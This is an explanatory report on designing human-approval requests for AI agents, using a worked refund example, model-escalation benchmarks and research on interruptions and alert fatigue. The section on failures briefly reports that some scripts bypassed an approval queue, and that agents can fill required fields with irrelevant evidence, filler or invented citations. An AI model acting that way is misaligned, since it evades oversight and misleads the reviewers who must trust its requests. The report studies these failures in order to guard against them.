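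TinyFish points out in a company newsletter that the resumed call is a retry and that the protocol doesn't itself prevent a repeated call from taking effect again. A refund could therefore be issued twice, as it could in LangGraph.

The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) forbids servers from asking for passwords or payment credentials through a form. Servers must instead send the user to a separate web page, so that the information doesn't pass through the AI application. An earlier revision (2025) recommends that applications show which server is asking and let users correct their answers before sending them.

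### Fuller lists

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, asks for much more than any of these formats does. Each request should name the owner of the decision, the outcome at stake, the supporting evidence, the options, the recommended action, the reason automation can't decide, what has paused, and the event that will resume it. The person should be able to answer the question in one line.

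The owner in Jarmak's format must be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, reduce its scope or let it continue. Someone without those powers would be accountable for a decision they don't control. The format also has an entry for what has paused. If the agent carries on while a request is open, later actions may already rely on the proposal by the time it is refused, but if every agent stops, one doubtful refund delays unrelated work.

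The list draws on Jarmak's own group of coding agents. Jarmak has not yet measured whether it saves people time or helps them catch mistakes.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes two overlapping lists of what an agent should send. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. Software can record the history without relying on the agent, but the reasoning is the agent's own account. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds the data sources, and in it AWS warns that showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality.

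AWS recommends storing this material before notifying the reviewer and making it available where she approves or refuses the request. The request itself should highlight the main factors. This partly settles the disagreement over length, because a short request can link to the full record. Jarmak also says the reviewer must be able to reach what the agent left out, since a tidy summary may otherwise hide the evidence that would prove it wrong.

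### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public services. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The article doesn't specify which fields an approval request must include, and an agent that handles ordinary shop refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk.

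An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Shahid and colleagues leave it to companies and regulators to decide whether a CHAP record would satisfy the Act.

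Singapore's framework is guidance and sets no compliance deadline. IMDA's advice to keep requests short but informative is more specific than Article 14, but companies still choose which fields to include.

### A complete request for the refund

The request below combines Jarmak's list with a deadline and a default, as in a CHAP whisper. It also has a field for what the agent doesn't know. The names, limits and times are invented.

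| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type | R-771, approval request | Recording system |
| Owner | Returns manager on duty, who may approve up to 5,000 dollars | Company rules |
| Question | Should the shop refund 4,000 dollars for order 58213? | Agent |
| Exact action | Pay 4,000 dollars to the card used for order 58213, plus a hash of these details | Recording system, from the tool call |
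| Stakes | The shop may never recover a wrong payment; a wrong refusal leaves the customer with a broken machine | Agent |
| Supporting evidence | Full text of clause 4.2, delivery record for 3 March, customer's email of 13 April with photograph | Agent selects, recording system copies |
| Explanation | The complaint came 41 days after delivery, so only the exception for damaged goods could apply | Agent |
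| Unknown | Did she phone on 4 March? The phone team can check. Does a call the next day count as "promptly"? The manager can decide | Agent |
| Options | Pay, pay another amount, check the call log first, offer a repair, refuse with a reason, ask the agent a question, pass to a colleague | Company rules and agent |
| Recommendation | Check the call log first | Agent |
| Why the agent can't decide | It can't open the call log and has no authority to interpret the policy | Agent |
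| Paused | This refund; the agent may handle other orders but may not promise the customer anything | Company rules |
| Resumes when | The owner's answer arrives with the same request number and hash | Recording system |
| Reply by | 5 p.m. tomorrow | Company rules |
| If nobody replies | Don't pay; send the request to the deputy manager and tell the customer about the delay | Company rules |

The request number links each answer to its question. LangChain uses identifiers this way when several parts of a LangGraph program pause at once. Without them, a yes meant for a 40-dollar refund could release 4,000 dollars. The owner field shows the manager that the decision is hers and within her limit.

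The request shows the question and the exact action separately because the agent writes the question, while the recording system copies the action from the tool call that will run. The manager can therefore see the amount and the destination even if the agent's wording is vague or wrong. The request also includes the stakes so that she can see how much care the case deserves and what each mistake would do.

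The supporting evidence and the explanation are separate for a similar reason. The agent chooses the documents, but the recording system copies them, so the agent can't misquote clause 4.2 or drop its second half. The manager can treat the explanation as a claim and check it against the delivery record.

The agent lists each unknown with the person who could resolve it. The software could also refuse to accept "pay" until the manager has answered both questions, so that a yes alone could not release the money.

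The options let her choose something other than yes or no, and the recommendation shows which one the agent favours. Here, the reason the agent can't decide is the same as the unknowns, but in other requests it could be different. An agent might have every fact about a 6,000-dollar refund and still lack the authority to pay it.

The last four fields are mainly for the software, which uses them to determine what to hold back, which answer to accept and what to do when time runs out. The manager needs to see only the deadline from these four, and so doesn't have to read every field in a fifteen-field request.

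### Failures a format can prevent

Missing context is the easiest failure to prevent. If the format requires agents to fill in fields for evidence and unknowns, the software can send a request back to the agent when those fields are blank, so the manager never receives "Approve refund?" on its own.

A format can also stop an approved action from changing before it runs. Suppose the manager approves 4,000 dollars, but the agent then tries to pay 4,400 to cover return shipping. If the approval includes a hash of the payment details, the new amount produces a different hash and the payment software can refuse the call. A CHAP approval can include a hash for this purpose. In one example, a new marketing chief at an advertising agency's client insists that the company never approved a tagline. The previous chief's signed approval settles the dispute because it contains the hash of the exact version.

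The hash protects the money only if the payment software checks it. *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposed internet standard, describes what that software could send back when it refuses an action. The reply lists which proof of authorisation is missing or out of date for that exact action. It doesn't give the agent permission or guarantee that another attempt will succeed.

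A matching hash doesn't guarantee that the action still makes sense. If the customer's bank reverses the original charge while the request is waiting, the refund's details stay the same but the shop would pay her twice. The approval therefore needs an expiry time, as well as the fresh check that LangChain advises after a long wait.

A request also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. LangGraph waits indefinitely, which keeps the money safe but could leave the customer without an answer for months. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. The wait can also be cut short on Amazon's AgentCore service, where an agent that stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes.

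A required default can still be unsafe. CHAP suggests a whisper that asks whether to refund or replace an item. If a developer set "refund" as the default, a manager's failure to respond in time would count as consent. For an approval request, the default should never be the action that needs approval. For a clarification question, a sensible guess may be fine if the agent can easily undo the result.

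### Failures it cannot prevent

Software can check that a field is filled in, but not that anyone reads it. Shahid and colleagues explicitly say that CHAP does not protect against a person who approves without reading or an agent that invents a citation. Requiring the manager to say whether the customer phoned makes a careless approval a little harder, but she can still click "yes" without opening the call log.

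An agent can also meet a format's requirements with irrelevant evidence. The photograph of the cracked boiler is genuine and would satisfy a rule that every request must include an attachment. It supports the claim that the machine is damaged but has no bearing on whether the customer reported the damage promptly. The format could require the agent to state which claim each item supports, but someone would still have to judge whether it does. A language model can also fill any compulsory field with plausible text, including "none" in the field for unknowns.

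A request format has no effect if the agent can bypass it. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human approval, but an audit found that some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing. Tallam's design instead blocks an action unless every relevant control permits it. Jarmak advises sending a real refusal through the system and checking whether the work stops.

Jarmak also suggests choosing evidence by asking what could prove each important claim wrong. The call log could disprove the customer's claim that she phoned, so the request should refer the manager to someone who can open it.

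## Tests of whether AI models ask at the right time

Several research groups have measured when language models ask for input, usually by giving them a decision or a task with missing information. In nearly all of these tests, another program plays the person, so the results are much better evidence about the agents than about the people who would have to answer.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

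DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the escalation thresholds that models use when nobody has told them how to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of asking a person. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone rated higher.

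Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and predicted the outcome. The percentage in the hint indicated roughly how reliable a prediction would be in that kind of case. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person. Every model escalated less as the percentage rose, but their escalation rates at the lowest percentages differed widely.

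The researchers summarised each model by the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they estimated by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates. The last column below applies the threshold formula in reverse to show how serious an error would have to be for that behaviour to make sense.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Suitable if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times as much as asking |
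| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No ratio |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that the model would escalate more than half of cases even if the prediction were known to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could have far fewer cases for its reviewers to check, even with the same instructions.

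The researchers then removed the hint, so the model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If it escalated as often as it had with a hint of 85%, they took 85% as that estimate. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Individual estimates are shaky because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly with the hint. Overconfidence was also largely separate from the threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but was still among the models that escalated most readily.

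Models chose better between acting and escalating when they were told how bad a wrong answer was and could also reason at length before answering. The prompt said a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should have acted only when it was at least 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without this statement and 64% with it. Letting it reason at length made no difference on its own, but doing so and including the statement raised the figure to 79%. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and reached 87% with both. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

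### Why the fine-tuned model needed a percentage

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got their best results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, or training it further, on worked examples. The examples showed how to convert the accuracy given in the hint into an error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the error rate is 9% and the result is 0.36, so the model should act. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which the training had left out.

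That score overstates the model's ability, because the hint in the prompt gave it the same percentage that the researchers used to define the correct choice. The model only had to copy the number and do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84% on the two sets of cases they checked. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

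The 84% score overstates the model's ability to decide when to ask, because it includes cases where a rough estimate of accuracy is enough. If an error is 50 times as bad as asking, the threshold for acting without asking is 98% accuracy, and if it is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. At either threshold, a rough estimate leads to the right choice in most cases. When an error is four times as bad, the right choice depends on the actual accuracy, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

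An agent handling the espresso machine refund has no such percentage. The shop could use its past decisions to calculate one for common types of refund, and fine-tuning might then be worthwhile. The shop would have much less evidence for a case that depends on a phone call nobody has checked.

### Putting a price on each question

In that experiment every escalation costs the same. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead charge more for questions that are hard to read or that the agent had no need to ask. They call the total for a task its user-attention cost, and each question adds:

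1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

A language model scores each question's readability out of 20 and its value out of 10. It sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply. A question gets a high value score only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation doesn't already contain it and the agent's tools can't find it.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4 units. If the customer had already answered the same question and the judge gave it a value of 0, it would count as 2.2. The units are for comparing agents and don't convert into minutes. The researchers gave the readability and value penalties equal weight before collecting any human judgments, so they did not adjust the formula to fit those judgments.

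They used this cost to study interruption budgets, which cap the number of optional questions an agent may ask in one task. The prompt states the limit and the software enforces it. Once the agent reaches the limit, the software withholds further optional questions from the user and instructs the agent to carry on with what it knows. Identity checks and confirmations that company policy requires don't count towards the limit.

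Eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6-Astra, attempted 382 tasks three times each. The tasks covered online shopping and customer support for retail, airlines and telecom. GPT-5.5 played a customer who opened with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

### What a budget saves and what it loses

With no limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task. The table shows the effect of limiting these questions. Some of its figures are calculated from the published averages. Reward is the score for completing the task, out of 100.

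| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward | Share of unlimited reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

Limiting an agent to one question loses about half of the 14 points that unlimited questions add to the score. Total reward obscures this loss because an agent that never asks anything already earns 72% of the unlimited reward, by finishing some tasks without help and guessing its way through others. With one question, it earns 86% and takes up about a quarter of the attention. The last column is therefore the one to use when deciding whether a limit is too tight.

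The results behind these averages also differ widely between kinds of work. In online shopping, one question preserved 93% of the gain, because the budget counts messages and an agent can ask about size, colour and price in one message. In the three support domains, one question preserved between 20% and 35%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the questions an agent asked beyond a limit of three were worth about half as much as the average question, at 1.8 points of reward per unit of the user's attention compared with 3.5. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly found that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, a limit makes sense for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention, but not for those who care more about the result.

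The right limit on questions also depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly and concisely had little effect. They asked 2.43 questions instead of 2.84 and used 16% less of people's attention, but gained no more from each unit of attention. The instruction sets no numerical limit and nothing enforces it, so each model can keep treating its own questions as necessary.

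Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the value-of-information rule from Dong and colleagues. Under the same budgets, three GPT models that used the rule scored 4.6 points lower than models without it when both took up the same amount of the user's attention. But this version scored each question by how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wanted. It did not estimate whether the answer would change the outcome, which is the main advantage of the original calculation, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

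The reduction in interruption load is smaller once the exempt messages are included. Agents with a budget still sent about 3.7 required confirmations and identity checks per task, which is more than the number of optional questions they asked without a budget. If each of these messages adds one unit of load, the reductions from budgets of one, two and three questions fall from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%. Many of the exempt messages are approval requests, so this kind of budget does not help a reviewer who gets too many of them.

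### Checking a question against memory

Even with a budget, the agent must choose which questions to ask, so Zhang and colleagues added a check called memory-guided review. When the agent drafts an optional question, a second call to the same model compares the draft with a stored copy of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent's tools have found. The model can then approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already available.

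With the same budgets, the check cut the demand on people's attention by another 13%, but average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. Agents asked 20% fewer questions with a value of 4 or below, but only 5% fewer with a value of 8 or above. The check added about eight seconds of processing to each task.

Without either part of the memory, the stored replies or the summary, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and reward was slightly lower than with no review for the same demand on attention. With the summary alone, the review removed a larger share of the poor questions than of the good ones, and reward was about the same as with no review. Adding the stored replies made the review more selective still. In telecom tasks with GPT-6-Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without any memory. Showing the reviewing model more of the recent conversation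 halved that rate, and the full memory reduced it to 1%.

In online shopping, though, the reviewing model often treated what a shop sells as evidence of what the customer wants. It might block a question about the customer's size because the product page listed waist sizes. About 95% of the questions it blocked there concerned something the customer had not yet revealed. As a result, agents with the check learned 23% of the customers' unstated requirements, compared with 28% for agents that had only a budget. A refund agent could similarly find the word "promptly" in the policy and wrongly decide not to ask the manager what it means.

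A stricter rule that required the reviewing model to justify each block raised reward on shopping tasks by about 5 points on three GPT models. The rule had seemed to lower reward on retail support in earlier trials, so the researchers used it only for shopping and reported it separately from their main results.

### Which questions people find tiring

To test whether the attention cost matches what people experience, Zhang and colleagues asked two professional annotators to judge which conversation in each of 120 pairs would be more tiring for the user. In half the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of optional questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators chose the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time.

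Nearly all of that agreement came from the value scores, which on their own predicted the more tiring conversation 74% of the time. The number of words in the agent's questions predicted it only 57% of the time, little better than chance. The annotators evidently minded unnecessary questions much more than long ones. The number of questions was also a fairly weak guide. When one conversation had more questions than the other, the annotators judged it more tiring only 62.5% of the time.

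The study used only two annotators, who read other people's conversations instead of answering questions in the middle of their own work. Length also had little chance to matter, because the researchers matched the equal-count pairs so that neither conversation was more than one and a half times as long as the other. The questions in them also differed little in readability. The study therefore doesn't show that a reviewer won't mind a page of supporting evidence. It does support cutting questions the agent could have answered itself before worrying about the wording of the rest.

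### Missed questions and false questions

Even when no budget limited them, the shopping agents learned only 31% of what customers had left unsaid. A penalty for taking up people's attention doesn't measure the questions an agent failed to ask, because it applies only to the ones it did ask. Other benchmarks hide facts from the agent and count how many it asks about.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each altered so that three to five essential details are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one database task, for example, the agent must count the "quick" pit stops without being told what counts as quick. The agent usually has to start work before it can notice the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these details in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it could just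 read the tasks.

The table shows the share of hidden details that each model failed to ask about and the share of its questions that weren't about any hidden detail.

| Model | Missed, database | False questions, database | Missed, programming | False questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
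| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

The GPT models mostly failed to ask about missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on database tasks, but on programming tasks nearly three in four of its questions were counted as irrelevant. Some of those may have been reasonable, since the simulated person rejects any question that isn't about a detail the researchers removed.

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts, but it solved only 39% when it had to ask for missing details. Part of this drop comes from the test's design. An agent must find every hidden detail to pass, so it can be moderately good at asking and still fail most tasks. For example, if an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four details, it will find all four in about 14% of single attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the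 time.

A benchmark also needs fully specified tasks to show whether an agent asks unnecessary questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models either a full description of a software fault or a vague summary of it, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked needlessly on 8% of the full descriptions and failed to ask on 44% of the vague ones. Strong encouragement reduced these rates to 3% and 18%.

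Other models reacted very differently to the same encouragement. Llama 3.1 70B asked needlessly on 93% of the full descriptions, up from 46%, while DeepSeek-v2 asked less often than before and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. These models are now old, but their different reactions are a good reason to test any instruction about asking on the model that will receive it.

Training can reduce missed questions, though it may add needless ones. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) rewarded a small model for asking about missing details. On a separate benchmark, the trained model asked something on 94% of vague tasks, up from 65%. It answered 62.5% of clear tasks without asking anything, down from 100%. All the published shares for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear tasks.

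Newer models still have trouble asking at the right time. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On its information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile phones, agents worded their questions well but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask.

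### What simulated users can't show

Simulated users don't tire of answering questions, so none of these tests can measure fatigue. They also don't measure delay, because the simulated user replies as soon as the agent asks. In the models from Wang and colleagues, waiting for a busy manager was a large part of the downside of asking a question.

The answers are also unrealistically reliable in some tests. In HiL-Bench, a relevant question always gets the correct answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a simulated user that answers only from the full description or says it doesn't know, and they acknowledge that it may be more cooperative than a real user. When a model has more freedom to make up answers, they can be wrong in ways that have little to do with how people answer. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it.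 Agents that received a contradictory answer scored about half as well as the others.

A test's result can reverse depending on how much information the simulated user volunteers. When Zhang and colleagues told the simulated customer to reveal only what the agent asked for, memory-guided review with a one-question budget raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points. When the customer followed the benchmarks' original instructions, the same review lowered the reward by 2.5 points. The researchers say they don't know which version is closer to real customers.

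Simulated users also don't resent repeated questions. A simulated returns manager who is asked for the same order number three times gives it each time, but a real one may start approving requests without reading them, or may stop using the agent.

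## Studies of interrupted work and hospital alerts

A person who stops to answer a request has to resume what they were doing afterward, which a simulated user does not. Researchers measured the effects of such interruptions long before language-model agents existed, usually by giving volunteers a main task and interrupting it with a second one. Hospitals have much more data, because prescribing software logs the warnings it shows to doctors and what the doctors do next.

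### How people lose their place

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of a skilled Northwest Airlines crew that failed to resume a task after an interruption. The pilots were going through their pre-flight checklist in Detroit when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about the wind. They dealt with the call but never went back to the checklist, took off with the wing flaps wrongly set, and crashed.

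Much shorter interruptions can also make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions about characters on a screen, such as whether one was underlined or in italics. The initials of the steps spelled "unravel", so the order was easy to remember. About every six steps, the students had to type characters into a box before carrying on. Two hundred typed four characters each time and the other hundred typed two.

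| Characters typed | Average interruption | Wrong step just after it | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Two | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The students were no worse at the decisions themselves. After the shorter interruption they were also no slower, so they often resumed at the wrong place without obvious hesitation.

Typing two characters took no longer than a normal step, so fading memory alone can't explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about one step keeps the next one active in memory, and that an interruption stops this by moving attention elsewhere. Most of the errors were one step away from the right place. Students were more likely to repeat a step than skip one after the longer interruption, but more likely to skip one the rest of the time.

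Pressing a key to approve a coding agent's command can take about as long as typing those characters. The table implies two to four extra errors per 100 interruptions, so a person who answers 80 requests a day would lose their place about two or three times. That assumes their work is as easy to lose track of as the students' task, which, unlike a half-written email, gave no clue on screen to the last step completed. Earlier studies mostly found that interrupted people resumed slowly but accurately. Altmann and colleagues think this may be because richer displays let people take time to work out where they had been.

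### Interrupting during a task or after it

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested whether it helps to wait until someone has finished a task before interrupting them. Fifty people did 18 tasks, such as adding numbers, reading a passage or filling in a form, each designed to take about 30 seconds. They also had to deal with 12 news summaries and share-trading questions, which appeared in the middle of a task for half the participants and just after one for the other half.

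People interrupted by questions mid-task took 3% to 27% longer on that task, not counting the time spent on the interruption. An addition task, for example, took 39.1 seconds instead of 31.5. The same questions caused no measurable slowdown when they came between tasks. People interrupted mid-task also found the interruptions about 64% more annoying than people interrupted between tasks did, and their anxiety rose by 11.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6.3 points for the other group.

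The mid-task group made about two errors in every ten tasks, twice as many as the other group. But people in the mid-task group made no more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people held back some attention because they expected to be interrupted. If so, an agent that might ask a question at any moment can make a person's work worse even when it doesn't ask anything.

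An interruption also added an average of 3 to 4.4 seconds to the main task, which matters most for short requests. For 80 five-second requests a day, this recovery time raises the total from about 7 minutes to between 11 and 13. For requests that take 90 seconds to read, it adds only 3% to 5%. Splitting one full request into several quick ones could therefore take more of a person's time than it appears to, especially since recovering from an interruption to a long report probably takes more than four seconds.

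Bailey and Konstan did not measure how well people answered the interrupting questions, because the questions had no objectively right answers. People answered them about 15% faster when they were in the middle of something else, although this difference could have been due to chance. An agent's request for a decision is also an interrupting question, so a manager who wants to get back to her own work may rush a $4,000 decision.

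### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people to play a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question about staff or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

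| Average result | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The interrupted participants finished the emails about 10% faster with no significant difference in errors, but they reported about a third more stress, as well as more effort and time pressure. Mark and colleagues think that people sped up and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. Bailey and Konstan's participants had less room to do this because sums can't be shortened the way emails can.

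The topic of the interruption made no difference to speed or errors, so an agent's question about the refund a manager is working on may disrupt her as much as a question about something else. But the errors were mostly typing and spelling mistakes, which don't show whether people made worse decisions. Each set of emails also took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up the faster pace all day.

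*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* studies a task closer to a reviewer's work. People who were interrupted while making a choice did not choose worse overall. The results are consistent with people remembering part of what they had learned before the interruption and combining it with what they learned afterwards. Which part they remember could still matter. In a refund case, a manager might remember the photograph of the cracked boiler but forget that the phone call is unconfirmed.

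### Who chooses the moment

McFarlane compared four ways of timing an interruption. In his experiment, 36 people each tried all four methods while playing a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. They had to bounce each jumper three times to get them to safety. In each round of four and a half minutes, players also received 80 small questions that required them to match two images by shape or colour. The game was hidden while they answered, but it kept running.

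| Method | When the question appeared | Jumpers saved | Answers to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arrived | Fewer than negotiated | Fastest, but most mistakes |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a brief flash on screen | Most | Late, with more left undone |
| Mediated | When few jumpers were on screen | Fewer than negotiated | Slower than immediate, but about as complete |
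| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest | Late, with more left undone |

One player, for example, saved 80 of 118 jumpers with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 with immediate or mediated ones and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane reports the group results as rankings, which can be converted into Kendall's W, a measure of how consistently people's results follow the same order, from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency). W is 0.67 for jumpers saved and 0.72 for how long questions waited, but only 0.16 for the number of wrong answers. Timing therefore affected game performance and delay consistently, but affected whether people answered correctly much less consistently.

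Letting people choose when to handle an interruption also let them delay responding. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), a shorter account of the same experiment, notes that players with negotiated interruptions were just starting later, not using the extra time to choose more carefully. A request that sits in an inbox until someone feels ready can be delayed in the same way unless it has a deadline.

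Much of the poor result for scheduled interruptions, or batching, probably comes from the game. Questions arrived often enough to put about seven in each batch, and a jumper needed all three bounces within 14 seconds, so players couldn't save falling jumpers while answering a batch. Batched requests should do less harm to a returns manager, who can usually leave an email unfinished for ten minutes without losing anything. Someone monitoring a live system, however, is in much the same position as the players.

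McFarlane also watched how people got back into the game. Some seemed to keep track of the hidden jumpers in their heads and moved the stretcher-bearers to the right place almost at once. Others had to study the screen to work out the situation again. People's ratings of their own skill did not predict how well they did. Of the 35 people who gave a valid ranking, 17 liked negotiated interruptions best, while nine put them third or last. A single default will therefore suit some reviewers badly, and asking reviewers how well they cope with interruptions is a poor way to choose it.

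### How often doctors override alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the published studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

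Overriding an alert can be the right decision. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the two flagged drugs together safely for years, or that the recorded "allergy" was an upset stomach. So an override is not always a sign of alert fatigue, the common term for when doctors have seen so many alerts that they stop paying attention.

Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, tried to separate good overrides from bad ones. Doctors in their study overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged a sample of these decisions and found that, on average, 53% were appropriate. Two types of alert show how little the override rate reveals:

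| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Doctors overrode both types of alert equally often, but their overrides were usually right for allergy alerts and usually wrong for kidney alerts. If every alert they accepted deserved action, they overrode about 21% of the allergy alerts that deserved action and about 76% of the kidney alerts that did. These figures correspond to the unsafe approval rate for an agent's requests and, like that rate, can't be calculated from the logs alone.

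### Too many alerts, or too few true ones

One explanation for ignored alerts is overload, because people have limited attention and each extra alert leaves less for the others. Another is that most alerts are false or give the doctor no new information, so people learn that responding is rarely worthwhile. Under the second explanation, ten alerts a day could be enough to cause the problem if nine were useless.

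The second effect can occur without overload. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people responded about as often as the alarms were true, so a low share of true alarms can reduce responses by itself. Responding this way is a poor strategy if missing a true alarm is much worse than checking a false one.

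Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of overload in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* reports that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept alerts with each additional reminder at an appointment, such as a prompt to offer a vaccination. At that rate, three extra reminders would reduce the likelihood of acceptance to about a third of its original level. Clinicians with more patients or appointments were no less likely to accept alerts.

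About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage that were repeats. But clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over the months, which counts against the idea that people simply get used to an alert. Responsiveness could still decline within a single sitting, such as a long session with a coding agent.

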